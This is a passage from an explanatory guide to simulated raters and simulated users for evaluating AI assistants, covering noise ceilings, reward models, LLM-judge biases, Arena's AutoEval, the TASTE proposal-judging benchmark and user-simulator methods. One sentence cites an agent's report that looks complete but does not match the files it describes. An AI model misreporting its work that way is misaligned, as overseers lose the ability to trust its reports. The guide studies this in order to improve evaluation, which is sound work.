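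Lin and Tomlin suggest that "partial models", which reproduce only the behaviour that matters for a particular task, may be enough. A simulated pupil for testing fraction explanations should have realistic misconceptions and lose them for realistic reasons, but its musical tastes don't need to be realistic. The limits of such a model also limit what its results can show. For example, a simulated pupil that never gets bored may help a team choose the clearer of two explanations, but it can't show whether anyone would read to the end.

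### The best score any simulator could reach

Suppose a simulated rater correctly predicts 70% of pupils' choices between two explanations. That would be disappointing if pupils nearly always agreed with each other, but it could be close to the best possible score if they often disagreed. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that disagreement. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a neuroscience methods paper, describes it as the performance of the true model, meaning the one that generated the data.

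A team can estimate it from how often people agree. For one pair of explanations, let q be the share of people who choose the more popular one. Two people picked at random agree if they both choose it or both choose the other:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters agree 65% of the time and every pair is equally contested, then:

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.65 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.77

A simulator that always picked the explanation most voters preferred would match about 77% of individual votes. No simulator could do better without information about the individual voter.

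Real items are rarely all equally contested, which lowers the best possible score. Suppose people are unanimous about 30% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 70%. They still agree 65% of the time overall (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), but the best possible score is also 65%. For any other mixture with the same overall agreement, the best possible score is between 65% and 77%. The team needs several ratings of each item to work out the figure for its own data.

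The ceiling also depends on what the simulator has to match. The votes of a larger panel partly cancel out individual quirks, so its majority is easier to predict than one person's choice. With 65% agreement and equally contested items, the figures are:

| What the predictor has to match | Perfect predictor of the majority | One more person, using their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 77% | 65% |
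| Majority of three people | 87% | 70% |
| Majority of five people | 92% | 73% |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | 77% |

A simulator that matches a five-person majority 80% of the time therefore beats a typical person but is still 12 points short of the ceiling. Comparing that 80% with the 65% agreement between two people would also be a mistake. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while an LLM judge matched their majority 72.0% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the LLM is compared with a group, while each person is compared with another individual. For a fairer comparison, the paper also removes one person at a time and tests both that person and the LLM against the remaining raters. The LLM did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

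*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge of images. The judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of four annotators, while each annotator's correlation with the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The paper reasonably concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. The judge is therefore a good substitute for one annotator, but a better judge might still be possible. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) calls a typical person's correlation with the group an "upper bound", but warns that models may exceed it.

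Using the same ratings to set the ceiling and to define the right answer makes the ceiling too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design preferences, has five raters for each pair of designs and uses the average share of votes for the winner, 74.1%, as a ceiling. A 3–2 vote counts as 60% agreement with the majority, but each rater's own vote helped decide that majority, and removing one of the three winning votes leaves a tie. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting the raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the predictor on the other. It treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of an error, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

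A simulator with enough information about a particular person could beat the majority predictor, but that person's own inconsistency would still limit its accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a reply "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). The overall figure is rough, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. Some researchers who simulate people from interviews use retests like this to adjust the simulations' accuracy scores.

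A person who chooses their usual favourite 80% of the time will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2², using the earlier formula). Even a simulator that always predicted the favourite would be right only about 80% of the time.

For ratings on a scale, researchers usually measure accuracy by correlation. If ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, and the simulator has to predict the average of k ratings, then:

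reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

ceiling = √reliability

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a noise ceiling for a model that predicts how safe a street looks. Raters disagreed a great deal (ρ = 0.138). With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the reliability of the mean rating is 0.54, which limits the model's correlation with those ratings to about 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.262, roughly 35% of that ceiling, so noisy ratings explain only a small part of its poor score. With 30 ratings per image, the ceiling would rise to 0.91.

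Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for unreliable ratings, but it can't correct for a badly chosen target, such as ratings that consistently favour flattery. A team also shouldn't settle a factual question by majority vote. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes agreeing with human labels from matching the true answer, two things researchers often confuse. For example, a simulator can correctly predict that most pupils will like an explanation even though it contains a false statement.

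### Groups whose views the majority hides

Suppose 80% of pupils' votes go to the pizza explanation and 20% to the rule. Every pupil might be a little undecided and pick the pizza explanation four times out of five. Or 80% of pupils might always prefer the pizza explanation, while the other 20%, who are learning in a second language and find the story hard to follow, always prefer the rule.

In both cases, two random pupils agree 68% of the time and a perfect majority predictor scores 80%. But in the second case, the predictor is right about every vote in the larger group and wrong about every vote in the smaller one. An assistant trained on its predictions would give everyone the pizza explanation, and the predictor's overall score would not show that this fails the smaller group. Retesting the pupils would distinguish the two cases, because they would agree with themselves 68% of the time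 in the first and 100% in the second. In the second case, a simulator that took account of each pupil's first language could also reach 100%.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method that scores a model against each person's stable opinion instead of the majority's label. Existing systems scored lower under this method than previously reported, drastically in some cases.

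Simulators may also represent some groups worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Balog and Zhai warn that models trained on internet text tend to over-represent dominant groups. They suggest simulating more users from missing groups, but this only helps if the simulated users respond as real users from those groups would.

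Even cleaning the data can change whose views count. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Demographic traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter wasn't simply removing one social group. But Ghafouri and colleagues don't show that the new verdicts produce a better model. A team that filters its raters should check how much this changes the result.

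Finding a hidden group takes more data than measuring the average. If a group makes up 5% of raters, it supplies about 75 of 1,500 judgements, so the margin of error is 11 percentage points for that group, compared with 2.5 for the whole sample. A team that wants to know whether its simulator works for those people has to recruit them at a higher rate than their share of the population, then give their answers less weight when calculating the overall average.

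## Building and testing a simulated rater

Once a team has chosen which judgement to predict, it can either train a reward model on people's choices or instruct an existing language model to act as a judge. A reward model needs thousands of human comparisons before it works. An LLM judge can be used the same day, so it is tempting to skip the testing that both methods need.

### Training a reward model

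The team starts by collecting preference comparisons. For the maths assistant, it might show pupils two explanations of 6 divided by a half and record which one each pupil finds clearer. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The model gives each response a score r and assumes that:

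P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If the pizza explanation scores 1.8 and the rule scores 0.4, the pizza explanation leads by 1.4, which means 80% of pupils are predicted to choose it. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.8 and 10.4 would give the same prediction. Because people only compare answers to the same question, scores can't show whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another.

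With a few fixed explanations, the team can work out the scores by hand. Suppose 80 of 100 pupils choose the pizza over the rule, and 60 of 100 choose a number line over the rule. If the team sets the rule's score at 0, the pizza gets ln(80/20) = 1.39 and the number line gets ln(60/40) = 0.41. The difference is 0.98, so the model predicts that 73% of pupils would choose the pizza over the number line, even though no pupil has compared them.

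That prediction can be wrong. If pupils split evenly between the pizza and the number line, no single set of scores could fit all three results. This can happen when people use different criteria for different pairs, or when the pupils include groups with different tastes. A few such comparisons are worth collecting to check the prediction.

The assistant will also write explanations that nobody has compared with anything, so the team needs a model that can score any text. A common method is to take a pre-trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each human choice, the training calculates a penalty:

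penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the response the person chose)

If the model gives the pizza an 80% chance and the pupil chooses it, the penalty is 0.22. If the pupil chooses the rule, the penalty is 1.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons. If 80% of pupils prefer the pizza, the total is lowest when the model predicts exactly 80%, so the method rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct favourites.

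The team can check the reward model's probabilities on comparisons it kept out of training. Among the pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance, people should choose that response about 80% of the time. The held-out comparisons should include new questions and responses from newer assistants, because the reward model will have to score these in use.

### Instructing an LLM judge

An LLM judge bases its verdict on the material the researcher supplies, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*. Besides the responses, this usually includes a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. A judge given only the question "Which answer is better?" has to infer what the team cares about. A rubric for the maths assistant could give the reader's age and knowledge of fractions, and instruct the judge to choose the explanation that would better help that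 reader work out 5 divided by a quarter. It should also specify how to treat false statements and whether the judge may call a tie.

The team then hides which model wrote each response and asks the judge to compare each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge gives the pizza explanation a 70% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a much weaker preference than 70%. If a judge returns only a winner and picks whichever explanation comes first both times, the team can count a tie or set the pair aside.

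*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tests how well language models propose research ideas. Its judge compares 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders, and a program checks that the two proposals have actually changed places. The benchmark excludes pairs from the ranking if the verdict depends on the order, and reports those pairs separately. The remaining pairs are probably easier to judge, so readers of such a result need to know how many pairs the researchers excluded.

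Finally, the team combines the verdicts, either by computing a win rate or by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them as if they were human votes.

Some of a judge's mistakes come from missing evidence. You et al. give the example of an agent's report that looks complete but doesn't match the files it describes, which a judge can't detect by reading only the report. They survey newer "agentic" judges that run code, inspect files or look up sources before deciding, and find that these improve results unevenly on preference-based tests. When a judge rates a tutor's explanation, the missing evidence is what the pupil does after reading it, which the judge can't look up if the pupil hasn't read it yet.

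### AlpacaFarm and what replaced it

In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford released AlpacaFarm, an early attempt to simulate annotators for research. They wanted to compare methods of training on human feedback without paying for new feedback every time. Their simulated annotators were OpenAI models told to choose the better of two answers.

AlpacaFarm deliberately made its simulated annotators disagree. It used 13, which differed in the underlying model, the wording of the instructions and the examples they received, and then reversed 25% of their choices at random. An annotator that otherwise always made the same choice would therefore agree with itself only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). That is not far from the 68% for people who repeated comparisons of ChatGPT replies three days later.

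The variability mattered because a single consistent judge is easier to learn from than a crowd. When Dubois and colleagues trained models for too long on real human preferences, quality fell. The noisy pool of simulated raters reproduced this decline, but a single GPT-4 judge did not. They also repeated their comparison of training methods with real people, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated one.

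AlpacaFarm's evaluation method soon became more widely used than its simulated training data. It led to AlpacaEval, a public ranking in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a fixed reference model's. AlpacaEval dropped the random reversals because a ranking needs to be stable. Its judge also favoured long answers, and a 2024 version corrected for length.

By then researchers were checking such tests against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, compared three LLM-judged tests with the votes on 20 leading models. MT-bench had a rank correlation of 91.3% with the human ranking, but it could separate only 22.6% of model pairs with 95% confidence. The group's new test, Arena-Hard-Auto, had a similar correlation (94.1%) but could separate 87.4% of pairs,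 and it cost about $25 per model.

A correlation above 90% with human votes is not evidence that a test simulates people. Auto Arena, another automated ranking from the same period, reports that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with no judge, had a 90.1% rank correlation with them. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so almost any sensible test will put a wide range of models in roughly the right order.

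### Predicting the Arena ranking within an hour

Arena, the company that now runs the site, has since trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which uses this reward model to predict where a new model will rank before people have voted on it. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes four steps:

1. Sample real questions from the site, each with an answer that another model gave.
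2. Have the new model answer the same questions.
3. Score both answers with the reward model, and turn the gap into a probability that a person would prefer the new one.
4. Treat these probabilities as votes, add them to the human votes on all the other models, and calculate the ranking in the usual way.

The result is ready in less than an hour, and Arena replaces it once enough people have voted. Only the new model's position depends on simulated votes, because the models it is compared with already have human votes.

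Arena says its text reward model predicts people's votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. The difference comes mainly from hard questions where both answers are good. Arena found that LLM judges struggle to choose between such answers, while a model trained on votes can still detect which one people prefer.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released after that. This is a good design because the reward model had never seen votes on the models it had to rank. The predicted and live rankings had a correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15.

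Arena also explains why the reward model needs regular retraining. People's expectations change, and as models improve, the obvious failures disappear and the remaining differences become more subtle. A tie is ambiguous because it can mean both answers were good or both were bad.

AutoEval inherits any faults in the ranking it predicts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested models on Arena and published only selected scores, and that some had much more access to Arena's data than others, which made it possible to tailor models to the site.

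### Why a correlation of 0.98 can mislead

Whether AutoEval's accuracy is enough depends on how close together the candidates are. Suppose a simulated rater's predictions are typically wrong by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), and the errors have nothing to do with how good the models are. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of S points, then:

correlation = S / √(S² + 10²)

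| Spread of the models' true scores | Correlation between predicted and true scores | Chance of ranking two random models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.98 | 94% |
| 20 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| 10 points | 0.71 | 75% |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 65% |

The rater is equally accurate in every row. The correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.45 only because the models become more alike, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

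A public ranking covers models of very different strength. In late October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the Arena site, listed 200 models with scores from 953 to 1,528. On Arena's scale, the probability that a model beats one that scores d points lower is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The top model would therefore win about 96% of votes against the bottom one, a result that takes very little skill to predict.

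A research loop mostly compares a model with a slightly changed version of itself. The pre-launch win rates of Meta's chat models, 50.2% to 52.5%, would correspond to gaps of about 1 to 17 points on Arena's scale. Most of that range is below the 15-point gap at which AutoEval made no mistakes. Arena says models within 5 points of each other are indistinguishable even with its live votes.

AutoEval made no mistakes on pairs more than 15 points apart. If the "over 90%" figure covers every pair more than 10 points apart, then all the mistakes were on pairs between 10 and 15 points apart, and AutoEval's accuracy on those pairs was lower than the overall figure.

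A weak correlation can still be useful. If a team has ten candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect rater would, on average, pick one about 7.7 points better than the mean. The rater in the bottom row of the table would pick one about 3.4 points better, at almost no cost. Arena suggests using AutoEval this way, to shortlist candidates from a large pool before people vote. Skipping the vote because the correlation was 0.98 would be a mistake.

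The calculation assumes that the rater's errors on different models are independent, which may be wrong for closely related models. Two versions of one assistant behave alike in most ways, so much of the rater's error could cancel out when their scores are compared. But if the new version differs mainly in something the rater overvalues, such as longer answers, almost all of the predicted improvement could be error.

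### What sways a judge

According to *DesignTaste* (2026), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' 2023 study analysed three familiar biases in LLM judges, which can be swayed by an answer's position, its length, and whether they wrote it themselves. Formatting can also sway them.

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because the team can swap two answers without changing anything else. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton did this with 19 models in *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals (not the graphic-design dataset of the same name). Swapping two proposals changed Claude Fable 5's probability estimates by an average of 4 percentage points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25.

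But asking again in the same order also changed the answers, by 4 points for Fable 5 and 16 for Qwen3.7-Max. So Fable 5 showed no sign of position bias beyond its ordinary inconsistency, and well over half of Qwen's apparent bias could be inconsistency too. A team that measures only the effect of swapping the order will overestimate the bias.

Averaging over both orders cancels a consistent preference for the first answer, but it can't make an unsure judge accurate. Models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score worse on *TASTE* after averaging (correlation of −0.46).

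To test whether a simulated rater is biased by length or formatting, researchers have to edit the answers it rates. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues took pairs of answers and exaggerated one feature at a time, such as length, list-like structure or jargon. The simulated raters preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people's preferences in about 40% of cases. The researchers then gave reward models extra training examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, but disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

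Another correction is statistical. The researcher adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b × (length of A − length of B)))

Fitting this to the verdicts estimates b, the effect of length. Setting b to zero afterwards gives the expected result if both answers were equally long. The length-corrected AlpacaEval uses a similar method. Arena applies a similar correction to its human votes, and its default ranking adjusts for style, because length and formatting also sway people.

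That makes the right correction harder to determine. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 55% of the time and the judge does so 70% of the time. A team that wants to predict people's choices should reduce the judge's figure to 55%. Reducing it to 50% makes sense only if the team has decided not to satisfy this preference, which is a decision about the target. Length can also be a sign of quality, since an explanation with a worked example is longer than one without.

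A judge's preference for its own style is the hardest bias to isolate. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need human verdicts on the same answers. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, both long obsolete. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25 points higher, but the researchers thought their data too limited to settle whether the models favoured their own answers.

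The usual precaution is to choose a judge that isn't one of the competitors, as *What Proves You Wrong* does. This may not be enough if a competitor learned from the judge's writing. Many public training datasets, including some that the agents used in the four-day ByteDance experiment, contain the output of stronger models, so a small model can pick up a judge's style without being related to it.

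### Judging research proposals

Expert judgement of research is much harder to simulate than ordinary preferences between chat answers, because few people are qualified to give it and those who are often disagree. An automated research agent that could predict which project experts would choose could avoid wasting months on a bad one.

To build *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

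On first reading, the researchers' preferences agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, those who said they were strongly confident agreed with researchers outside the conversation 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores produced no such improvement, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. An analysis of the transcripts traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.

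The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They compared that researcher's choice with scores from the two researchers who had not taken part in the discussion, and found 77% agreement. In their summary of *TASTE*, they also report a more conventional figure of 83%, based on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

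The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The worst scored 41%, and the average was about 52%. If 19 people had tossed coins for all 92 pairs, the best of them would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which model is the better judge. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by the same amount when it graded proposals one at a time.

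Strong performance on general tests of AI agents did not carry over. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on those tests, according to the summary of *TASTE*, but scored only 51% and 48%.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to the question each proposal answered, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. The rubric told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. Fable 5 judged 69% of the pairs with different questions correctly, but only 31% of the pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

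The models also seem to weigh qualities differently from the researchers. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel, the answers predicted the researchers' choices fairly well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51). But those answers had almost no connection with the models' own choices, which followed their judgements of importance. In principle, a team could ask a judge about each quality separately and learn from human data how much weight to give each one, but it would need far more than 92 pairs to do this reliably.

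Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier choices had mixed effects. With the rubric and examples together, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Both changes could be due to chance. The models' written reasons suggest they used the examples to form crude rules about which techniques a researcher liked.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. One of the paper's authors agreed that it would be more accurate to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader noted that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web, so both might have judged better under other conditions.

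It is also unclear how far the result applies to other research. In the same discussion, the author distinguished research that a clear metric can score from research that is hard to verify, and expected models to get much better at judging the first kind as developers optimise for such metrics. The weakness that *TASTE* found may be specific to research that is hard to verify, or to the tastes of ten particular people.

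A larger test could help tell these apart. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. That is more than ten times as many items, but the reviewers scored the finished papers rather than the proposals, and soundness is only one part of what makes a project worth doing.

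Even a judge that finds real faults may not lead to better research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that each spent up to six days on a question from an unpublished paper. AI reviews of their drafts raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and the experts rejected both papers.

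### A checklist for accepting a simulated rater

- Write down whose judgement the rater should predict, what decision depends on it, and the smallest difference between candidates that would change the decision.
- Test it on fresh human judgements of newer systems and new questions. About 320 independent comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points. Comparing two raters, or checking a small group of users, takes more.
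- Compare its accuracy with the noise ceiling, with how well one more person does, and with a trivial rule such as "choose the longer answer". A rater that barely beats the trivial rule has learned very little about people.
- Report how often it picks the right winner at each size of gap, especially the gap that matters for the decision. Don't accept a single correlation across a wide range of models.
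- Check its probabilities. If people choose its 80% favourites only 65% of the time, it will exaggerate improvements.
- Swap the order of the answers, and also repeat the question in the same order to see how much the rater changes its mind anyway.
- Make answers longer or reformat them without changing what they say, then show the same edited pairs to people. The rater should shift about as much as people do.
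- Choose a judge from a different family of models than the candidates, and find out whether any candidate learned from its output.
- Look separately at its accuracy for each group of people the product serves.
- Agree in advance which results will go to people. Near-ties should, and so should any improvement that comes with a sudden change in length or style.
- Set a date for the next test, and bring it forward if the assistant changes a lot. Passing these checks says little about how the rater will behave once an assistant trains against it, which needs a test of its own.

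## Building a simulated user

A simulated user has to reply to the assistant, keep pursuing a goal, and decide when to stop, whereas a simulated rater only has to judge what the assistant wrote. Methods for building a simulated user differ in where they get the description of the person and whether they train the model that writes the user's messages.

Suppose a shop wants to test an assistant that handles returns. A customer's new rain jacket is too big, and they want a medium before a trip on Friday. The table shows how five methods, in rough order of effort, might write the customer's opening message. The messages are illustrative, not output from real systems.

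| Method | Illustrative first message |
|---|---|
| Prompt a general model | "Hello! I recently received my rain jacket, but unfortunately it's too big. Could you please help me exchange it for a medium before my trip on Friday? Thank you so much!" |
| Add a real person's habits to the prompt | "hmm the jacket is too too big, can u change to medium pls" |
| Train a model on real people's messages | "jacket too big how do i return" |
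| Train a model on people's aims and feelings | "I leave on Friday. Can you really get a medium here by then, or should I buy one somewhere else?" |
| Retrain a model while measuring its realism | "swap rain jacket for medium before friday" |

### Prompting a general model

The builder prompts a language model to play a user, giving it an identity, a goal and a set of facts. The prompt tells the model to reveal the facts gradually and output a stop signal when it has finished. A program passes messages between this model and the assistant. The method needs no real data, and a first version can be ready in an afternoon.

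The main failure of prompting a model to play the user is that the model keeps acting like an assistant. In one test from *Flipping the Dialogue*, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Prompted models slipped back into the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of these conversations. They also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

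Choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably make a simulated user more realistic. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones. The real pupils' results varied widely, but the scores of pupils simulated by two Gemini models clustered near perfect, and more tightly with the more capable model.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted the average assistant activation from the average user activation. The resulting direction pointed away from traits such as "cooperative" and "accommodating".

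Adding this direction to the activations while the model wrote made its requests shorter and more casual. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining, so it takes more effort than prompting and less than training. Choosing the strength is difficult. When the model had to predict where real users would give up, the strongest setting raised the share of conversations it abandoned from 48% to 67%, but it picked the right moment in only 4.4% of them, the same as without the added direction.

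Builders often try to fix a simulated user's excessive politeness by describing a mood in the prompt. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate such instructions, some more than others. When told that it was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with behavioural instructions and 514 without them.

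Some scenarios in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, contain such instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the retail tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Part of the test's difficulty had come from the simulated customer's acting, so scores obtained with different simulated customers aren't comparable.

### Borrowing a real person's habits

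RealUserSim, built by Zhu and colleagues at Salesforce, replaces invented moods with habits taken from real conversations. They started with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and kept 21,637 English conversations of at least three turns. GPT-4o read each person's history and wrote up to 15 commands for the simulator, each with examples from that person's messages. One command was to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with examples such as "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the simulator how far to take each habit.

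RealUserSim produced 7,275 profiles. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) had already extracted user profiles from real dialogues, but it trained a model on them. A RealUserSim profile instead goes into the prompt of any model, next to the task. The simulated customer asks for what the task specifies and writes the way the profile describes.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of profiles by simulating 600 real conversations with and without them, after removing any examples that came from the conversation they were testing. A judge compared the simulated and real users on five features, and profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. The average for the other four features, which concern personality and style, rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so they still failed to match two thirds of the time. GPT-4o wrote the profiles,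 played the users and judged the results, so human judges might give different figures.

Simulated users typically fail because their style interferes with the task. In one airline scenario, a simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", without naming the two that the task specified, and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might also be unclear, but would probably object on seeing the wrong bookings cancelled. A profile drawn from someone's chats about homework or recipes contains little evidence of how that person would handle a refund.

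In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) instead derive the commands from the differences between what a person wrote in each real conversation and what four prompted simulators would have written at the same points. A language model finds these differences and turns them into commands. They then train a small model on these commands to write new ones for other users. This targets both the faults that prompted simulators share and the habits that distinguish one person from another.

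A simpler option is to skip the commands and show the model similar human messages at each turn. Meshi and Goldman tried this with more than 4,000 shopping conversations between people and either a helpful assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one. Although the simulator's examples came only from conversations with the helpful assistant, its messages showed more frustration with the unhelpful one, as people's messages had. A prompted simulator's messages stayed polite and patient.

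### Training on the human side of conversations

*Flipping the Dialogue* introduces UserLM, a language model trained to write the user's half of a conversation, whereas most companies train models to write the assistant's half. UserLM's training data came from 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, and the model learned to predict each user message from that summary and the conversation so far.

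A conversation with four human messages gives five training examples, one for each message and a fifth that teaches the model to output an end marker after the assistant's last reply. The summary has to be fairly vague ("exchange a jacket for a smaller size"), because the model repeats a summary that contains every detail. Without a summary, nobody can direct the model to a chosen task.

Training takes little compute by current standards. The larger, eight-billion-parameter version took 227 hours on four GPUs. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 0% to 3% for prompted models' messages. It also stayed in the user's role in 94% of the conversations where the assistant asked for the answer.

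*Flipping the Dialogue* also helps explain why better assistants don't make better simulated users. The best starting point for a simulated user was a base model. When the researchers started from finished assistants, the larger one predicted real people's messages worse than the smaller one. Size did help models trained for the user's role, as the larger UserLM beat the smaller one on all six measures of behaviour. Among prompted models, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six. More capable models may therefore become better simulated users, but only if they are trained for the role.

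The researchers then had simulated users bring maths and coding problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o playing the user and 57.4% with UserLM. The lower figure may well be closer to what real users would experience, but no real people attempted the same tasks. UserLM conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, against roughly 85% for the prompted models, and more often added demands that weren't in the task. The simulator could therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

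The main weakness of this method is limited control. A builder can give UserLM a goal for the whole conversation, but can't easily ask for a customer who corrects the assistant in the third message. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) instead works with single messages, distinguishing those that start a new task, change the current one, correct a mistake, supply information or accept an answer.

### Descriptions that give away the ending

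Builders of simulated users often label real conversations after reading them to the end, then train a simulator to follow the labels. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this method can make a new assistant look no better than the old one.

Suppose 80% of customers buy when an assistant recommends jacket A, and 20% buy when it recommends jacket B. The old assistant recommended each jacket half the time, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "bought". A team trains a simulator to follow this label, then tests a new assistant that always recommends jacket A. Real customers would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated customers buy only 50% of the time, because only half of the runs begin with an instruction to buy.

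The error also grows with the length of the conversation. To correct the simulated results, the team would have to give more weight to conversations that are likelier with real users than in the simulation. If every turn adds at least η to the relative variance of these weights, then after T turns:

variance ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, the variance is at least 1.6 after ten turns and 5.7 after twenty. A few heavily weighted conversations would then dominate the result, even if the simulator's messages sound natural.

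The risk is greatest for labels such as "ends up angry" or "easily frustrated", since a bad assistant may have caused the anger. A summary such as "exchange a jacket" is much safer, though it could still include a request the user made only because of something the old assistant said.

Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest describing only what was true before the conversation began, such as the customer's deadline and level of patience. The simulator can also update the customer's mood at each turn, using only what has happened so far. If the new assistant finds a medium jacket straight away, the impatient customer never becomes angry. They also suggest giving the simulator information about the assistant it will face.

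### Training on aims and feelings instead of wording

Two customers can want the same thing and phrase it differently, so a model trained to imitate a person's exact words can pick up their tone without capturing what they mean. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained by imitation matched people's tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

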